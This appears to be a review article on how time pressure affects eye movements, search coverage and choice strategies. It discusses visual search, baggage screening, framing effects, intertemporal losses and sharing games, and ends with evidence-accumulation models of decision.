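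Looks did get shorter under time pressure in a richer scene. In *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2026), students wearing virtual-reality headsets looked for a named object, such as a mug or a pillow, among 24 objects in a living room. The 39 students in the analysis found about 93% of the targets when they had no time limit, and accuracy was 11 percentage points lower when they had three seconds.

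Part of that difference is automatic, because a search that takes four seconds counts as a success without the limit and as a failure with it. To see whether students also searched differently, the researchers compared only successful searches that took less than three seconds. These took about as long and covered about as many objects with the limit as without it. But hurried students spent 25 milliseconds less on each object. They first looked at the target 66 milliseconds later and then needed 83 milliseconds less to confirm it.

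El Iskandarani and Riggs think the shorter looks may have contributed to the lower accuracy, since people took in less from each object. That is possible, but this comparison included only searches that ended with the right object. They also offer a more direct explanation, which is that the room was wider than the headset's field of view, so a student who first looked the wrong way had little time to turn around.

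Some of the loss under time pressure was avoidable with more effort or better-directed looking, at least in a short and fairly easy task. On some trials, students earned one or ten points for finding the target, and the best performers won money. Under the same three-second limit, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate when they could earn points than when they could not. They also looked at fewer objects before finding the target, and ten points helped no more than one.

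Both experiments always included a target, so people knew there was something to find. In airport screening, most bags contain nothing dangerous, and the screener has to decide when to stop looking. The stopping rule matters again here because a thorough search and a hasty one usually end with the same correct answer, that the bag is safe.

In a simulated baggage-screening experiment by McCarley (2009), which both newer studies describe, people searched X-ray images and were told to favor either speed or accuracy. Those who favored speed made fewer and shorter fixations, with longer jumps between them, and missed more targets. But when they looked at a target, they recognized it as well as the others did. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found that people who screened luggage under time pressure searched less of the image. In another X-ray simulation, where the target was a letter, Rieger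 and Manzey (2022) found that people under time pressure explored the image less and were worse at detecting the target.

In several of the experiments, hurried people examined less of what was in front of them, but the details varied. Jumps became longer in McCarley's task but shorter under the tightest limit in the letter displays. An instruction to hurry may also work differently from a hard cutoff, since people who are only told to hurry can still take extra time over a doubtful case.

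### Errors of coverage and errors of judgment

A person can miss something because they never looked at it, which is an error of coverage, or because they looked and decided wrongly, which is an error of judgment. If c is the chance that a reviewer looks at a fault and r is the chance that they recognize it once they have looked, then:

chance of catching the fault = c × r

chance of missing it = (1 − c) + c × (1 − r)

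The first part of the second formula is the error of coverage and the rest is the error of judgment. Some invented numbers show why the total alone is not informative:

| Reviewer | Looks at the fault | Recognizes it after looking | Caught | Missed without looking | Missed after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 95% | 80% | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| Hurried, covers less | 70% | 80% | 56% | 30% | 14% |
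| Hurried, judges less well | 95% | 59% | 56% | 5% | 39% |

The two hurried reviewers catch the same share of faults, but one misses faults by looking at less of the material, while the other looks at nearly all of it and recognizes fewer of the faults. A display that leads the eyes to every part of the material would help the first reviewer but do little for the second. In the table, the reviewer who covers less also makes fewer errors of judgment than the unhurried one, 14% instead of 19%, even though both are equally able to recognize a fault. Raw counts can therefore mislead, and researchers who want to measure judgment have to count only the faults that people looked at.

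McCarley's result is the clearest evidence that haste mainly reduces coverage, because it separates coverage from recognition. The snack experiment is consistent with this, since students chose well among the snacks they had seen. But a comparison like McCarley's could miss a decline in people's ability to judge difficult targets, because the targets they still find in a hurried search may be the more conspicuous ones, which are also easier to recognize.

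The line between a lack of coverage and an error of judgment also depends on what counts as looking. If a reviewer's eyes rest on a faulty number for a tenth of a second, an eye tracker may record a fixation, and the miss then counts as an error of judgment, even though the reviewer may have had too little time to read the number. Shorter fixations can therefore make a lack of coverage look like an error of judgment. Researchers could check whether people who missed a fault had looked at it more briefly than people who caught it.

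Reviewers can find some faults only by comparing different parts of a report. For example, a total on one page may contradict the figures on another. If a reviewer has a 70% chance of looking at each, independently, they will see both only 49% of the time. Even then, they may have to go back to the first figure to compare the two, which hurried readers do less often. A recording could show fixations on both figures without showing whether the reviewer compared them.

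## Whether people switch from comparing whole options to comparing single attributes

A person who can't look at everything might read one option through and neglect the others, or check every option on one or two attributes. In simulations by Payne and colleagues, the second strategy worked better under severe time limits, and many researchers expect hurried people to use it. If they do, their eyes should move less within options and more between them. Two eye-tracking experiments measured this, and one found a clear shift toward comparing attributes while the other mostly did not.

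### Choosing films in 18 to 3 seconds

Franco-Watkins and colleagues tested 129 students on tables of information about films, with time limits of 18, 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3 seconds. The limits tightened from block to block for 65 students and relaxed for the other 64. Everyone also did one block without a limit, immediately before or after the 18-second block. Each table cell opened only while the student was looking at it. The best performers could win money, but the researchers didn't tell students which strategy would do best.

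Each block contained four tables in which one film was the weighted additive choice, another was the lexicographic choice, and the third was neither. The researchers scored each block as the share of weighted additive choices minus the share of all other choices. A student who always made the weighted additive choice scored 1, and one who never did scored −1.

Scores fell at the tightest limits because people made fewer weighted additive choices. They could have switched to the lexicographic rule, failed to finish adding or guessed. The scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart, since a lexicographic choice and a pick of the third film lower the score equally, and someone guessing at random would average −.33.

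The researchers also counted the students who followed one rule in at least 19 of the 28 tables:

| Group | Students | Weighted additive | Lexicographic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits relaxed, higher working memory | 31 | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| Limits relaxed, lower working memory | 33 | 24% | 12% | 64% |
| Limits tightened, higher working memory | 33 | 33% | 3% | 64% |
| Limits tightened, lower working memory | 32 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

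These percentages correspond to 49 students who consistently followed the weighted additive rule and 7 who consistently followed the lexicographic rule. Few students usually followed the lexicographic rule, but some may still have switched to it when time was shortest. The six-second and three-second blocks contained eight tables in total. A student who used the lexicographic rule for those eight and the weighted additive rule for the other twenty would still count as consistently following the weighted additive rule.

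The lexicographic rule was also less of a shortcut here than it seems. It requires looking at only three cells in two of the four tables, but ties raise this to five in another and nine in the last.

Ignoring information can take effort too. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, 2017), people guessed which of two countries would have the higher economic output. One group was trained to use a lexicographic rule, and the other to count how many of seven indicators favored each country. With a two-second limit, the counting group followed its rule as well as before, but the lexicographic group did much worse and could reliably use only the most important indicator. The indicators changed places on every trial, so the lexicographic group had to find the right one each time. When a second experiment made this search easier and counting harder, the result reversed. In the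 film tables, the most important attribute was always on the left, so ties are a more likely obstacle there than finding the right column.

The students' eye movements didn't change in the expected way either. The average search index stayed above zero at every time limit, so their gaze moved mainly within films rather than between them. This is weak evidence of a strategy, because random looking would also give a positive index in this table. Each film also occupied a row, which people would naturally read from left to right.

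Students searched more option-wise as the session went on, whether their time limits were getting longer or shorter. If time pressure made people compare attributes, the students whose limits got shorter should have searched less option-wise from block to block. Practice with the table would explain the results better than the deadline does.

Students who searched more option-wise made more weighted additive choices, with correlations between .19 and .51 in the timed blocks. Under the three-second limit, search direction predicted these choices better than the number of cells opened did. These results support the usual link between search direction and strategy for this task, but the correlations compare different students, so they don't show that any student changed strategy.

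Fixation duration had no such relationship with strategy. It fell at the strictest limits only among students whose limits tightened, and by then those students had also had the most practice. In the other group it stayed about the same, possibly because the extra time lengthened fixations while practice shortened them.

### Working memory and the order of the deadlines

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while processing more. It matters when a table's cells are hidden, because students have to remember what each cell contained after it closes. Franco-Watkins and colleagues measured it by having students check simple sums while memorizing letters, then recall the letters in order. They split the students into two groups at the median score, 44 out of 75.

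They expected students with higher working memory to keep using the weighted additive rule for longer. This happened only when the limits relaxed: 55% of the higher group followed the rule consistently, compared with 24% of the lower group. When the limits tightened, the two groups chose similarly. The lower group made only slightly fewer fixations overall, so the difference probably came from how students used the information rather than how much they could take in.

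Franco-Watkins and colleagues suggest that people who start out under time pressure may settle into a simple method, and that those with lower working memory are slower to give it up when they get more time. People who start with plenty of time can learn the more demanding method and keep using it. The researchers therefore propose shortening deadlines gradually so that people can get used to them.

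The results support this advice only in part. Among students with lower working memory, 13 of 32 followed the weighted additive rule consistently when the time limits tightened, compared with 8 of 33 when they relaxed. Among students with higher working memory, 11 of 33 did so when the limits tightened and 17 of 31 when they relaxed. Overall, the order made almost no difference (37% and 39%). No group went straight from ample time to a three-second limit, so the experiment can't show whether gradual tightening is better than a sudden deadline. The benefit may also be smaller when all the information stays visible and people have less to remember.

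### Choosing between losses with a three-second limit

Zhou and colleagues found a clearer shift in a simpler task. They asked people to choose between a smaller loss soon and a larger loss later, such as paying $20 in 5 days or $30 in 40 days. One way to decide is to discount each loss for its delay and compare the results. A common formula is:

perceived loss = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k describes how quickly a loss seems to shrink as it moves into the future. If k is .02 per day, the $20 loss feels like $18.18 and the $30 loss like $16.67, so the person prefers to pay later. Another way is to compare the attributes and ask whether 35 days of delay are worth an extra $10. A third is to look only at the amounts and choose to lose $20.

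Discounting requires looking at each option's amount and delay together. In the other two methods, people move between options on the same attribute, but only the last method ignores information. Even so, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Scale or Output Format*, associate attribute-wise search with heuristics, and Goh and Stevens (2021) do the same for many attribute-based models.

For the experiment on losses, the researchers recruited 72 people with an average age of about 21 and excluded three for choosing the worse option in pairs where one was obviously better. Everyone made choices with a three-second limit and without one, and half started with the limit. Participants began with the equivalent of about $10 and could lose some of it depending on their choices.

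| Average | No limit | Three-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time (seconds) | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| Mean fixation duration (milliseconds) | 201 | 180 |
| Search Measure (negative means attribute-wise) | 0.29 | −1.76 |
| Share choosing the later, larger loss | 56% | 51% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and Zhou and colleagues interpret them as a shift toward heuristics.

The limit was not very tight. Without it, people took just under three seconds on average. In *The effect of incentives on intertemporal choice*, Yang, Chen and Liu (2022) found a typical time of about 2.8 seconds for similar choices between losses with no limit. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people missed the deadline in only 25 trials, fewer than 1%, and on average used just half their time. The deadline worked more like an instruction to hurry, so the results describe how people search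 when they feel rushed, not how much they can do in three seconds.

### How large the change in direction was

The main evidence for a shift toward comparing single attributes is that the Search Measure fell from near zero to clearly negative. A shorter search alone would not have made it negative.

The score is hard to translate into actual eye movements, however, because Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether they scored each choice separately and averaged the scores, or pooled each person's moves over fifty choices. Judging by the decision times and fixation durations, a hurried choice involved about six moves. If they averaged the scores, about three quarters of the moves were attribute-wise under the limit, compared with about half without it. If they pooled the moves, the share rose only from about 50% to 54%. They probably averaged, since Yang and colleagues, who share an author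 with them, averaged their measures over choices.

Zhou and colleagues report taking the square root of the Search Measure to make the data fit their statistical model, but the average score under time pressure was negative, and a negative number has no real square root. They may have added a constant first or treated positive and negative scores separately, but they don't explain, and the choice affects the size of the estimated effect. They also write in their discussion that the Search Measure increased under time pressure, which contradicts their results and is presumably a slip. Their data are public, so other researchers can check the calculation.

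The screen layout could also have contributed. In the loss task, the two options were side by side, with the amount and the delay one above the other, so moving the eyes horizontally meant comparing the options on one attribute. In the film table, a horizontal movement stayed within one film. As time ran short, people made more attribute-wise moves in the loss task and, if their limits were tightening, more option-wise moves in the film task, so both shifts were toward horizontal movement.

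Hurried people may fall back on their habit of reading from left to right. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* describes an earlier finding that time pressure strengthens this habit. Zhou and colleagues varied whether the amount or the delay was on top, but eye movements between the options were horizontal either way. Placing one option above the other for half of the participants would have separated the effect of reading habits from that of strategy.

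Search direction also varies for reasons other than time pressure. *Temporal Discounting and Search Habits* describes experiments by Reeck and colleagues in which some people searched mostly within options and others mostly between them, and those who searched between options made more patient choices. According to *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing*, people search more by attribute when outcomes feel more distant in time or concern people they are less close to. But these differences don't explain the shift in the loss experiment, where the same people made both sets of choices.

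### Whether the choices fit a heuristic

Under time pressure, the share of people choosing the later loss fell by only five percentage points, to almost exactly the level expected from random guessing. The share would have fallen to nearly zero if everyone had looked only at the amounts and chosen the smaller loss, or risen to nearly 100% if everyone had looked only at the delays and tried to postpone the loss. Hurried people may instead have used the same method as before but made more mistakes.

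A mixture of people using different heuristics could also average 51%. Results for each person would help distinguish this from random error, since people who make random errors should be near 50%, while people who always use a single attribute should be near 0% or 100%. Some participants did report afterward that they had tried to minimize their losses or get them over with early.

The direction of the change doesn't show whether people switch to comparing single attributes. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* notes that some researchers think people automatically favor immediate rewards and others think the opposite. The preference for later losses also varies between experiments by much more than five points. In the study by Yang and colleagues, which used different amounts and delays, people chose the later loss 79% of the time.

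Zhou and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether the deadline affected choices through eye movements. The analysis multiplies the deadline's effect on a measure by that measure's association with the choice. The product was +.055 for fixation duration and −.050 for the Search Measure. The shorter fixations were associated with choosing the later loss more often, and the more attribute-wise search with choosing it less often. If both are signs of the same heuristic, it is hard to see why they would affect choices in opposite directions.

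The total effect of the deadline in the mediation analysis was −.044, with a 95% confidence interval from −.164 to .073, so it was not statistically significant. The five-point drop is probably still real, because a separate analysis of individual choices found it, but the mediation analysis doesn't explain it. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects should add to the total, but the published figures add to −.065, not −.044. The researchers also did not manipulate either eye-movement measure, so the association of each with choice could have other causes.

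It is also doubtful that unhurried people do the calculation that hurried people supposedly give up. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* found that people made a median of 7.5 fixations when choosing between gambles described by four numbers, and concluded that they were probably not multiplying amounts by probabilities. Their fixation durations and pattern of eye movements stayed the same throughout each choice, with no sign of a later stage of calculation. If people treat delayed losses similarly, hurried participants had no discounting calculation to abandon. The Search Measure of 0.29 without time pressure is consistent with this, since it is close to what random looking would produce.

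### Where the evidence is strongest

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment directly. The nearest recent study, *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, used a stricter limit of one second. Its first experiment recorded which option people looked at first, and how often and how long they looked at each, but not the direction of their moves between attributes. Tohidi Moghaddam (2025), in *Information search strategies within domain vs. across domain*, measured direction but compared types of choice rather than levels of time pressure. People searched more by attribute when both options belonged to the same domain, but their behavior was otherwise unchanged.

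Choice data collected without eye tracking give some support to the idea that people change strategy. According to *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, Olschewski and Rieskamp found that people choosing between gambles used somewhat more non-compensatory strategies under time pressure. But people can use such strategies whether they search by option or by attribute.

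The best evidence that time pressure changes whether people compare by option or by attribute comes from young adults who had about a second and a half to choose between two options with two attributes each. Pieters and Warlop also found that hurried consumers changed how they scanned a set of brands. The evidence is weaker for larger tables. Payne and colleagues found at most a slight change with 15 seconds and none with 25. In the film experiment, the direction of the change depended on the order of the deadlines, even with limits as short as three seconds. Testing the same people at several limits in random order, with the rows and columns swapped for half of them, would separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of practice and reading habits.

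## What people look at first and how it decides the choice

People who stop looking early have to decide from what they looked at first. If a deadline also changes where people look first, it can change their choices even when they weigh what they see in the usual way. Researchers have tested this idea mainly with the framing effect, in which people's preferences change when the same outcomes are worded differently.

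Suppose someone receives 60 points and has to choose between a gamble and a sure option. The gamble offers a 25% chance of keeping all 60 points and a 75% chance of losing them all, so it is worth 15 points on average. An experimenter can word the sure option as "keep 15 points" (the gain frame) or "lose 45 points" (the loss frame). Either way the person ends up with 15 points, but people tend to gamble more when they read the second version. The size of the effect is:

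framing effect = share who gamble in the loss frame − share who gamble in the gain frame

Someone who cares only about the outcomes scores zero, however much or little they like to gamble.

### Framing effects with a one-second limit

On a dual-process account, a deadline should enlarge the framing effect because people don't have time to correct their fast emotional response to the wording. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2016) tested this with 195 students in California. The effect grew from 19 percentage points with no time limit to 34 points with a one-second limit.

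In that experiment, the researchers told students to respond quickly in one condition and to maximize their money in the other, and only the unhurried students saw their earnings after every choice. Two further experiments used the same goal and feedback in both conditions, and the framing effect still grew under time pressure. It rose from 13 to 18 points in a group of 13 people, and from 4 to 14 points in a group of 52 when the limit fell from three seconds to one. So differences in instructions and feedback can't explain the whole result. Guo and colleagues interpreted it as support for a fast, intuitive system.

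Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the experiment with an eye tracker to test another explanation. They suspected that a deadline changes which option people look at first, and that many people then decide before looking at the other one. Of the 61 people who completed the experiment in Toronto, the analysis of choices included 45 and the analysis of eye movements included 40. Fourteen people, the largest group excluded, had too often picked a clearly worse option when they had plenty of time.

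Without a time limit, people gambled on 52% of trials in the gain frame and 64% in the loss frame, a framing effect of 12 points. With a one-second limit, they gambled on 34% and 64%, an effect of 30 points. The whole increase came from the gain frame, where hurried people took the sure option more often. Roberts and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier data and found that deadlines consistently had less influence in the loss frame.

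### From the first look to the choice

People began each trial looking at a cross in the middle of the screen, with one option on each side. Each option was a pie chart in two shades of gray, one for points kept and the other for points lost. For a person whose "keep" shade was light, a sure gain was a solid light circle and a sure loss was a solid dark one. A gamble with a 25% chance of winning was one quarter light and three quarters dark.

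The charts were too far from the cross for people to read the numbers, but people could probably still tell the shades apart. Their first looks suggest that they did, since they could not know in advance which side the gamble would be on. Without a time limit, they looked first at the gamble on 42% of gain trials and 58% of loss trials. With a one-second limit, they did so on 32% and 60%. Under the deadline, then, people looked first at the sure option more often in the gain frame, with no reliable difference in the loss frame. Their choices showed the same pattern.

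Hurried people were also more likely to look first at a gamble when it had a high chance of winning, which meant that more of it was in the "keep" shade. Without a time limit, this tendency was weaker and not statistically significant. Roberts and colleagues predicted both the shift in first looks and the influence of the shades before collecting the data. The shades may also explain why the deadline had so little effect in the loss frame. Most gambles had a fairly low chance of winning, so most of their area was in the "lose" shade and they were hard to tell apart from a sure loss.

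The evidence on how the first look affects the choice is more exploratory. Hurried people tended to choose whichever option they had looked at first, in both the gain and loss frames. Looking first at the gamble multiplied their odds of choosing it by about 2.3 in the gain frame and 1.6 in the loss frame, but had no reliable effect without a time limit. Roberts and colleagues had predicted that hurried people who looked first at the sure option would go along with its wording, taking a sure gain but avoiding a sure loss. The data did not support this, and the researchers note that they did not specify their first-look explanation in advance.

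A first look could have this influence in two ways. In a gatekeeping effect, people decide before they have looked at the other option, so it has little chance of being chosen. In a primacy effect, people look at both options but give more weight to the first. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran another exploratory analysis, comparing trials on which people had looked at only one option with trials on which they had looked at both.

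The results suggested gatekeeping. In trials where people looked at only one option, they nearly always chose it, with or without a deadline. The deadline made such trials much more common. People decided after a single fixation in 54.4% of hurried trials, compared with 11.7% of unhurried ones.

When hurried people looked at both options, they tended to choose the second one, which is the opposite of a primacy effect. Roberts and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that people were satisficing, or taking the first option that seemed good enough. Someone who saw "keep 40 points" would accept it at once, while someone who saw "keep 8 points" would look at the other option. A further post hoc analysis supported this explanation, finding that hurried people were less likely to look at the second option when the first was worth more. The amount made no difference when the first option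 was a sure loss.

If people satisfice, choosing the first option that seems good enough, they look at both options mostly when they dislike the first. That alone would make them favor the second option on those trials, which could hide a small primacy effect. The experiment found no evidence of a primacy effect, but that doesn't rule one out.

### How much the first look explains

A rough calculation suggests that first looks account for about half of the increase in the framing effect under time pressure. People made only one fixation on 54.4% of the trials with a deadline. If they had always chosen the option they looked at on those trials, and had gambled on the rest as often as they did without a deadline, they would have gambled on about 41% of gain trials and 62% of loss trials. The framing effect would then have been about 21 percentage points, halfway between the 12 points without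 a deadline and the 30 points with one.

The stopping rule could explain some of the rest. The calculation assumes that people stop equally often after every kind of first look. If they are quicker to accept a sure gain than a gamble, they will choose more sure gains than the first looks alone would predict.

It is also uncertain whether the first look caused the choice. A person who notices the shade of a sure gain from the corner of their eye may already want it and look at it only to confirm. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* describes evidence for both directions of influence: gaze gradually shifts toward the option a person ends up choosing, but people are also more likely to choose an option when an experimenter draws their attention to it or shows it for longer. It is therefore plausible that looking influenced the choices in Toronto, but Roberts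 and colleagues did not control where people looked, so they couldn't measure how much.

These results weaken the argument that larger framing effects under time pressure are evidence of a fast, emotional system. In Toronto, the deadline changed what people took in at the start, as well as cutting off a later stage of the decision. Roberts and colleagues don't reject dual-process accounts altogether. They point out that people might use the slower system to decide to look for gains first when time is short, in which case the larger framing effect would partly result from deliberate planning.

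### A larger effect that first looks do not explain

The first experiment in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* used a similar task with 26 students, but their points were not worth any money. The framing effect grew far more than in Toronto:

| Average | Toronto: no limit / one second | 2026 experiment: no limit / one second |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled, gain frame | 52% / 34% | 36% / 11% |
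| Gambled, loss frame | 64% / 64% | 49% / 85% |
| Framing effect (percentage points) | 12 / 30 | 13 / 74 |
| Looked first at the gamble, gain frame | 42% / 32% | 66% / 50% |
| Looked first at the gamble, loss frame | 58% / 60% | no significant change |
| Fixations per choice | 4.8 / 1.5 | 9.8 / 5.0 |

In the gain frame, the deadline again made students look first at the sure option more often. But first looks can't explain most of the change in choices. In the loss frame, students gambled much more often under the deadline, although where they looked first did not change significantly. In the gain frame, students under the deadline looked first at the gamble half the time but chose it on only 11% of trials. If they had mostly chosen what they looked at first, the two figures would have been much closer.

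The paper proposes an explanation based on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the exact details of a choice and its gist. A hurried person may register only the gist, taking the sure option when it means "I get something for sure" and avoiding it when it means "I lose something for sure". This explanation fits the choices in both frames, but the experiment did not test it directly, and the paper describes its evidence for the mechanism as indirect.

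The published figures are also inconsistent. Hurried students reportedly looked at the sure option for 616 milliseconds and at the gamble for 502, a total of 1,118 milliseconds per choice. But their average response times were only 654 milliseconds in the gain frame and 681 in the loss frame, and the deadline was 1,000. Each trial ended when the student responded, so they can't have spent longer looking than choosing. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy. Without a deadline, the total looking time (2,283 milliseconds) is close to the average response time (2,273), so the problem seems to be specific to the hurried trials.

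The number of fixations under the deadline may also be wrong. Five fixations in two thirds of a second would be more than seven per second, which is faster than people normally move their eyes, so it is unclear how often hurried students looked at both options.

The size of the framing effect is also uncertain. In the main analysis, students with no time limit gambled on 49% of loss trials. In another analysis, they gambled on 69% of these trials when the sure option was on the left and 57% when it was on the right. The sure option appeared equally often on each side, so the overall figure should be about 63%, not 49%. That would make the framing effect without a time limit about 28 points instead of 13. The deadline would still have increased the effect a great deal, but by less than the main analysis suggests.

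### When the experimenter decides what comes first

In the second experiment, 24 students saw one option half a second before the other. This time the deadline did not significantly increase the framing effect (p = .10), despite the paper's title. An experiment this small could have missed a moderate increase, but the result doesn't confirm the large increase found in the first experiment.

Hurried students gambled more often when the gamble appeared first (54% of trials) than when it appeared second (41%). Without a time limit, students gambled slightly less often when it came first (46%, compared with 50%). Under the deadline, order had the clearest effect in the loss frame, where students gambled on 71% of trials when they saw the gamble first and 53% when they saw the sure loss first. In the gain frame, the difference was not statistically significant.

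This is more direct evidence that early information can affect a hurried choice, because the experimenters, not the students, controlled the order. It doesn't separate gatekeeping from primacy, though, because the paper reports no eye movements for this experiment. We can't tell whether the students ignored the second option or looked at it and gave it less weight.

### Time pressure and risk in other studies

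The wider literature does not support the general rule these experiments might suggest, that hurried people play safe with gains and take risks with losses. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 results from 83 papers with 65,574 participants. Time pressure increased people's preference for risk in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in 61.5%. These percentages reflect only the direction of each result, not the size of the typical effect.

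Belli and colleagues then looked for differences between studies that might explain the disagreement. Time pressure was more likely to increase risk-taking when researchers compared a deadline with no deadline than when they compared a tight deadline with a looser one. It was also more likely to do so when people learned about the risks from experience than when they read a description of them.

Framing also mattered, but in the opposite direction from the experiments above. Time pressure reduced risk-taking more when the outcomes were losses than when they were gains, which would tend to shrink the usual framing effect. For example, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, found that time pressure made people more cautious about losses and did not affect their choices between gains.

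The average may hide differences between countries. According to Consumer Researcher's summary of the meta-analysis, *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, hurried people took more risks with losses in cultures that emphasize economic and physical security, such as India, and the pattern reversed in cultures that emphasize self-expression, such as the United States. The summary swaps the two percentages given in the published abstract. Culture can't be the whole explanation, since Guo and colleagues found the usual pattern among students in California, and it was stronger under time pressure.

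Roberts and colleagues suggest that the display may matter, because deadlines have tended to increase framing effects in studies with pictures and reduce them in studies with more text. People can spot a sure gain among pie charts at a glance, but they have to read a paragraph to find one described in text. This would fit Pieters and Warlop's finding that hurried shoppers skip text more than pictures.

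Deadlines also often differ in length. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects. In 40 seconds, people can read both options several times, so their first look is unlikely to decide the choice.

### Priorities depend on the task

If hurried people look first at what matters most, their first looks should change when something else starts to matter most. *The Games We Play* (Teoh and Hutcherson, 2022) tested this with two games about sharing money. In both, participants could accept a proposed split with a partner or keep a default of $50 each. The actual payments were one fiftieth of these amounts.

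In the dictator game, the partner must accept the participant's decision, but in the ultimatum game the partner can reject it, and then both get nothing. Even a selfish participant therefore has reason to check the partner's share in the ultimatum game, to judge whether the partner will accept, but can ignore it in the dictator game.

The researchers ran the experiment online and tracked people's mouse movements instead of their eyes. Two boxes hid the amounts for the participant and the partner. In the first study, 100 people clicked to open the boxes and had either 3 or 10 seconds to decide. In the second, 204 people only had to move the mouse over a box to open it, and the shorter limit was 1.5 seconds.

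Under the shorter time limits, people opened fewer boxes and more often decided without seeing both amounts. Time pressure made people more likely to open their own amount first in the dictator game and their partner's first in the ultimatum game. Both changes were clear in the second study. In the first, the two games differed as predicted, but neither change was statistically significant by itself.

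Most people's priorities did not reverse completely. Even when playing the ultimatum game under time pressure, 59 of the 102 players in the second study looked first at their own amount on more than half of the trials.

What people opened first also predicted what they chose, as in Toronto. In both games of the second study, hurried people who opened their partner's amount first had about twice the odds of making the more generous choice. With more time, the order made no reliable difference. The researchers did not control which box people opened first, so generous people may have been more interested in their partner's amount. But this would not readily explain why the order mattered more when time was short.

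Time pressure made people less generous in the dictator game in both studies. In the ultimatum game, it had no effect on generosity in the first study and reduced it in the second, though by less than in the dictator game. This difference between the games was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the 16.5% of that study's hurried trials in which people chose without opening either box.

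Researchers have often used deadlines in such games to test whether people are selfish or generous by instinct, with conflicting results. Teoh and Hutcherson argue that the results conflict partly because people have different reasons to look at their partner's outcome in different games. Hurried choices may then reflect what seemed most useful to look up in that game, as in an earlier eye-tracking experiment on altruistic choice, and reveal less about people's character.

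### Ratings as ready-made summaries

When people shop online, other people's ratings may be the most useful information to look up. Ammons, Parker and Chen (2021), in *Time Pressure and User Ratings on Consumers’ Choice and Eye Fixations*, asked people to choose among fictitious brands of the same type of product. People looked more at products with higher user ratings and chose them more often. Time pressure led them to decide faster, make fewer fixations and choose five-star products more often, with no similar increase for lower-rated products.

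A rating condenses many judgments about a product into one symbol, so a hurried shopper can use it instead of comparing features. Shoppers may also stop searching once they see five stars, much as people did in Toronto when they saw a large sure gain. But Ammons and colleagues did not establish that people chose this way. Hurried shoppers may have seen the same features as other shoppers and given the rating more weight.

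A machine's recommendation, like a product rating, is a summary. A hurried reviewer might read it first, find it plausible and approve it before examining the evidence. This is an inference, since participants in the shopping study saw no machine recommendations and weren't asked to look for errors. The brands were fictitious, so there was no correct choice, and relying on the ratings may have been sensible. To test whether a deadline makes people accept bad recommendations, researchers would have to include some that are wrong and show the evidence against them on the same screen.

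## A switch of method, or the same process stopped earlier

Hurried people look at less information, and their choices depend more on what they looked at first. They may be using a different method from unhurried people, or using the same method but stopping earlier.

*"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker, 2024) describes an old experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Their median answer was 512 when they saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 when they saw the same numbers in reverse. The correct answer is 40,320. The usual explanation is that both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. If so, they used the same method, but stopping early made their answers depend on where they started.

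### Three explanations and what they predict

On a dual-process account, a deadline leaves people with their fast, automatic response. On the strategy-selection account of Payne and colleagues, people pick a decision rule that takes less effort when time is short. On an evidence-accumulation account, people use one process throughout. Support for the options builds up as they look, and they choose when it reaches a threshold, which they lower under time pressure.

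| Account | Gaze under a deadline | Choices under a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-process | No agreed prediction; in a strict version, quick scanning replaces slow, step-by-step reading | More of the intuitive response, whatever that is in the task |
| Strategy selection | A different search from the start, often concentrated on the most important attributes | Errors mainly where the most important attribute favors the wrong option |
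| Evidence accumulation | The usual search, ending sooner | More errors between close options, and more influence of the first look |

Horstmann and colleagues reasoned that if deliberation is a separate process with little capacity, as in the strict dual-process version, people who deliberate should make long fixations, look at fewer items and rarely go back to them. The Bonn results contradicted all three predictions. But in less strict theories, deliberation only checks or corrects the automatic process, so both groups could scan the table in much the same way.

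### An accumulation model with attention

The attentional drift-diffusion model is an accumulation model in which an option gains support faster while the person is looking at it. Each look changes a running total:

looking left adds: left − θ × right

looking right adds: θ × left − right

Here, left and right are the values of the two options, and θ is the weight of the option that the person isn't looking at. The person chooses left when the total reaches the threshold on the positive side and right when it reaches it on the negative side. Suppose left is worth 5, right is worth 6 and θ is 0.3. The person looks left first and then alternates:

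| Look | Eyes on | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | right | −4.5 | −1.3 |
| 3 | left | +3.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | right | −4.5 | −2.6 |
| 5 | left | +3.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | right | −4.5 | −3.9 |
| 7 | left | +3.2 | −0.7 |
| 8 | right | −4.5 | −5.2 |

The same rule can produce a hasty choice or a considered one, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of 3, the person chooses left after one look, although right is better. With a threshold of 5, they choose right after eight looks.

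If the person looks right first, they choose right after one look with the lower threshold and after three looks with the higher one. The first look therefore determines the choice when the threshold is low, but affects only how long the choice takes when it is high. Each pair of looks, one at each option, adds (1 + θ) × (left − right), or −1.3, so the advantage an option gets from being looked at cancels out over time. If θ were 1, gaze would make no difference, and the person would choose right at either threshold.

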